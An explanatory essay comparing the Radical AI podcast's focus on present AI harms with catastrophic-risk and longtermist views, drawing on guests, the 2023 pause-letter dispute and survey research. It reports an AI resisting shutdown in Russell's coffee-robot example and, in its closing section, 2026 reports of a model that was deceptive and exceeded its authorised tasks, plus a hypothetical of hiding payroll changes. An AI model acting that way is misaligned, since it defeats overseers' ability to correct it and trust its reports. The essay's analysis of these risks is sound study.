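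It seems fairer to assign blame according to who could have prevented the harm. In Benjamin's health example, a coder could have questioned the use of past spending, and a hospital could have checked which patients the software was missing. Only the company could have changed the product for everyone, so it would carry most of the blame. The patients could have done nothing to prevent the harm. Benjamin thought there was "enough responsibility to go around", and she wanted laws to enforce it because she didn't trust the industry's goodwill.

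Dividing the blame this way requires knowing who decided what. Raji had found that machine learning engineers often made important choices without recording them, and among other reforms, she wanted companies to write those choices down as they made them.

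## How the podcast's outlook compares with catastrophic-risk and longtermist views

The harms that Smith and her guests described usually fall on particular people, such as a patient whom software overlooks or a resident whom the police wrongly visit, whereas an existential risk threatens everyone at once. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about research on AI and existential risk, describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's future potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if it killed no one.

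Longtermism is a moral view that isn't specific to AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, who did much to popularise it, defined it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He argues that future people matter, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that actions today can make their lives better or worse.

A longtermist might accept all of that and still think engineered pandemics are a bigger threat than AI. Someone else might worry about AI killing everyone purely for the sake of the eight billion people alive today. People also often conflate three claims about AI: that it could cause a catastrophe, that this is likely to happen soon, and that preventing it should come before dealing with present-day harms. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the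 Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but they gave no date and didn't say that dealing with discrimination should wait.

### Smith on killer robots and the point of no return

Smith mentioned killer robots only in passing in a 2020 conversation with Byford, while wondering who would be responsible if a machine taught itself to behave in ways its makers hadn't coded. She said it might change "fundamentally", then took the word back. She said that would be going too far unless robots were "wanting to kill society", and she was "adamantly against that view of AI". She gave no argument for this and immediately returned to the question of responsibility.

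Smith clearly rejected the film version, in which machines turn on people because they want them dead, but it's hard to tell how much more she meant to reject. Researchers who worry about catastrophe rarely rely on that version. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch someone's coffee. It has a reason to stop anybody from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot needs no feelings or grudge for this, only a goal and enough ability to work out what would get in the way. Smith may have found this far-fetched too, but she didn't discuss it.

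Smith was more relaxed about consciousness. Although robot consciousness kept coming up on Sci-Fi IRL, her podcast about science fiction, she told Byford that she didn't think it was "quite relevant to us yet", and that it might become relevant in five or ten years, or 50, or never. When he later asked whether AI can be conscious, she said yes, because humans haven't agreed what consciousness is and so can't say that a machine lacks it. That is a good reason not to rule out machine consciousness, but a weaker reason to say yes. Russell's robot would resist the off switch whether or not it was conscious, so neither answer affects his example.

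When Byford asked Smith for her own pessimistic view, she said she tried not to think about it. She expected that if nobody from ethics or the social sciences intervened, technology, and AI especially, would perpetuate racism, sexism and oppression until these problems were "no longer solvable".

Longtermists have a similar fear. MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He thinks advanced AI could cause it, partly because software can be copied and can last indefinitely. He has kept working on related questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, lists "persistent path dependence" among the subjects of a podcast interview with him. Smith and MacAskill both worry that AI could entrench a bad arrangement so firmly that later generations can't correct it, though Smith didn't use the term "lock-in"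 or draw this comparison, and nothing suggests that she had longtermists in mind.

They may not have the same degree of permanence in mind. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to people from poor districts. Fewer people there can start businesses, the districts stay poor, and next year's data seem to confirm that the program was right. This could go on for generations, but a legislature could still ban the program. It would be a lock-in only if such a ban were impossible, perhaps because the rulers had replaced their police and soldiers with machines and no longer depended on anyone who might refuse an order.

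If Smith meant "no longer solvable" literally, as permanent and worldwide, the outcome she feared might count as an existential catastrophe under Filan's definition. She was probably speaking more loosely, as people do when an interviewer asks about the worst outcome. Her point also doesn't depend on the distant future, because another 50 years of racism would be terrible for the people living through it, whatever happens afterwards.

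### Where the show came close

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at Cambridge who studied religion and AI, was the guest who talked most about frightening stories. In Radical AI's *Science Fiction, Science Fact, and AI Consciousness with Beth Singler* (July 2020), she complained that the public focuses on headlines about killer robots when it should worry about "invisible killer robots", the systems that already make decisions about people's lives, such as software used in parole decisions that draws conclusions from people's faces. She loves the *Terminator* films, but she objected to people passing off fiction as fact, as when the makers of a female-looking robot put it on chat shows and start a conversation about its rights. Some academics call that conversation a distraction from what companies owe the public, and Singler thought this was "a fair comment".

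Singler wouldn't say whether she expected a utopia or a dystopia, but she objected to the assumption that technical progress has to end in a superior artificial intelligence, because people who believe it may stop looking for other futures. She also told Mason, in *God in the Machine w/ Dr. Beth Singler*, that the more people personify AI, the less they see "the humans in the system".

Smith liked the phrase about invisible killer robots. In the discussion after the interview, she said algorithms were "really the heart of the matter". She thought science fiction could help people imagine a technology's unintended consequences but also be a "thought weapon" for scaring society about AI. She added that many technology organisations use their platforms to create whatever story they want without telling the public what is really going on.

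Jonathan Stray had the closest professional link to AI safety of the guests discussed here. When he appeared on Radical AI's *Measurementality* series in June 2021, he was a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. The series asked its guests how people measure the success of AI today and how they would measure it in the future they were working towards. The standards body IEEE SA, which sponsored the series, says on its *Measurementality Series* page that Stray's episode was about wellbeing and the environment, and how to understand "what we're optimizing for".

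That question matters just as much to people who fear a catastrophe. Imbue summarises a mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which users can't tell an AI system everything they want, so they give it a proxy goal. Pursuing the proxy helps them at first. But as the system optimises further, it sacrifices whatever the proxy left out, and the users end up worse off than when they started. For example, a music service that maximises minutes played might at first find people better songs but eventually keep them up until three in the morning. In the model, the remedy is to let users keep updating the goal.

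In his conversation with Smith, Byford gave the real example of YouTube's recommendations. He thought they were optimising for the wrong metric, because they kept people watching by leading them to "really suspect stuff". Smith added, "Conspiracy theories." Neither thought the algorithm's goal was to make people believe these theories. Smith's research field therefore deals with a mild form of the failure that worries Russell. Because a person can close YouTube, researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a severe form from this mild one.

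In May 2021, Radical AI devoted an episode to autonomous weapons. The guest, Steven Umbrello, studies how to design technology around human values. He described five levels of autonomy, from a drone whose operator picks every target to a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. He opposed a blanket ban on fully autonomous weapons because he expected the United States, Russia and China to refuse to sign and then build whatever they liked. He preferred rules forbidding systems that nobody can meaningfully control or that can't make the judgments the laws of war require.

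Those judgments can be difficult. In one of Umbrello's examples, a drone on its way to a target flies over a company of heavily armed fighters. The fighters can't hurt the drone, so he argued that they were in its power and that attacking them would be unlawful. But if the drone is escorting soldiers on the ground, the same fighters could shoot the soldiers and become a lawful target. He didn't think machines could yet make such distinctions reliably, and wanted commanders to have the final say.

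Umbrello also compared AI with nuclear power because it could have "catastrophic effects" and because today's designers leave later generations to deal with the results. His call for more "long term ism" sounds like MacAskill, but he was asking companies to monitor their systems for as long as anyone uses them, not arguing that the far future should come before the present.

The episode made Smith uncomfortable. She said afterwards that she and Doyle-Burke would rather nobody made these weapons. Her instinct was to leave every decision to humans, who can feel compassion, but she pointed out that both humans and algorithms make mistakes, and admitted to "confusion and worry and fear". Her remark to Byford about eight months earlier therefore doesn't show that she took lethal machines lightly. Governments order the weapons she feared and armies use them, so there would always be somebody to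 hold responsible.

Radical AI interviewed Emily Bender and Casey Fiesler about ChatGPT on 1 March 2023, when the chatbot was already famous. Existential risk didn't come up in the hour-long conversation. Bender, a linguist, said that a language model knows only how words are distributed in text, and that calling it an artificial intelligence was "ridiculous". Her description of what models know was fair for the start of training, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what later models could do. She had seen reports from archivists and medical librarians whose users wanted help finding information that ChatGPT had given them. She also explained how crude filters can skew a model. If developers try to remove pornography by deleting every web page that contains certain words, they may also delete pages where gay and transgender people talk positively about themselves.

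Fiesler, one of Smith's doctoral advisers, thought it was too late to stop the technology and that developers should concentrate on reducing harm. Bender wanted developers to keep the option of stopping altogether if their tests went badly. Many people who fear a catastrophe want the same option for different reasons. Smith admitted that when she used ChatGPT, she found its answers "scarily accurate" and totally trusted them, even though two experts had just told her not to.

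None of Radical AI's episode descriptions from its launch to mid-October 2020, or from the first months of 2021 to August 2023, announces a discussion of existential risk or longtermism. The record is incomplete between mid-October and late December 2020, but two episodes are known from that period. Radical AI (2020) released a panel on AI and civil rights on 18 November, and AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2020) introduced an interview with Kate Darling about people's relationships with robots. Other episodes from those weeks are harder to trace, and a short description can easily leave out a passing remark. The notes to the farewell episode don't show whether the hosts commented on a dispute that had broken out that spring.

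### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.) They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI does today. With one unstated step filled in, their argument runs roughly as follows:

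1. AI systems already do serious harm. Companies exploit workers and take people's data to build them, synthetic text and images spread oppression and pollute public information, and a few people gain more power.
2. People and companies cause this harm by what they choose to build and sell, so regulators can hold them accountable.
3. The "powerful digital minds" that the letter warned about are imaginary.
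4. The public and lawmakers have limited attention, so time spent on imaginary dangers is time taken from real ones. (This is the unstated step.)
5. Regulators should therefore concentrate on what companies are doing now, by requiring transparency and accountability and preventing exploitative labour.

There is plenty of evidence for the present harms. The point about human responsibility is also good, but it isn't a reason to worry less about catastrophe, because a company that released a catastrophically dangerous model would be responsible for that too. The argument is weaker where it treats future dangers as imaginary. A danger that hasn't happened yet can still be likely, and governments prepare for pandemics caused by viruses that don't exist yet.

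Bender has since made a broader case in *The AI Con*, written with Alex Hanna, a researcher at Gebru's institute. According to KQED's summary, they argue that AI's boosters and doomers are "flip sides of the same coin" and that people should question the idea that AI is inevitable. A company benefits when people believe its product could take over the world, because the product then seems worth buying, but this incentive doesn't show that the belief is false.

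Smith isn't known to have taken a position on the letter, the reply or longtermism. Her "thought weapon" remark is the closest she came. She shared the suspicion that frightening stories leave the public misinformed and that technology organisations tell stories to suit themselves. But she said this in 2020, about films and corporate publicity, and didn't accuse safety researchers of taking attention from people who were suffering. Gebru and Bender were both her guests, but that doesn't mean she agreed with their argument.

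Longtermists would reply that the critics have overlooked the scale of what is at stake. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes

1,000,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10,000,000,000,000,000 lives,

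or 10¹⁶. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. On these numbers, such a tiny reduction is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

This calculation also shows what alarms the critics. Next to 10¹⁶ lives, all the wrongful arrests in history count for almost nothing. The result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure to within a millionth of a percentage point, and on counting people who may never exist the same as people who do. Someone who distrusts this reasoning can still worry about extinction. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Critics can fairly ask where the 1% comes from and whether anyone knows how to reduce it, but they can't dismiss this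 argument by rejecting longtermism.

Another reply is that the two camps needn't settle the argument, because they want many of the same rules. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that people who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still agree on policies. A good candidate is requiring developers to let outside auditors examine their systems, which can help both an auditor who suspects a hiring program of discrimination and one who suspects a powerful model of deception.

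The two outlooks can also overlap. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, argues for building AI tools that people control instead of AI that replaces people, which is close to what Smith told Byford she wanted. On Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who spends much of his time on existential risk, raised concentration of power as a separate concern about superintelligence.

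Shared rules have limits, though. A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models wouldn't apply to a small program that claims to recognise criminals by their faces. A regulator with 20 inspectors would still have to decide where to send them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't change the analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.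 Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that one worry pushes out the other, but weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines in a survey isn't like years of news coverage, and although people can worry about both things at once, ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. Gebru and her co-authors were writing about what regulators should focus on, which the experiments didn't measure.

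### Misaligned models in 2026

Smith's rejection of the idea of robots that want to kill people is still a fair comment on science fiction. If she also meant it as a reason to set catastrophic risk aside, it is no longer a good one, because the current worry is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This offers some reassurance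 about the near term, but that won't last if the models keep improving and the safeguards don't.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

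Neither case requires a machine to be conscious or hate anyone, and neither shows that a catastrophe is close. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions could do ordinary damage long before it threatened humanity. For instance, it could change a company's payroll and hide the change. OpenAI held the model back, which is more than the "nothing" Deb Raji expected of corporate self-regulation when she came on the podcast. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.
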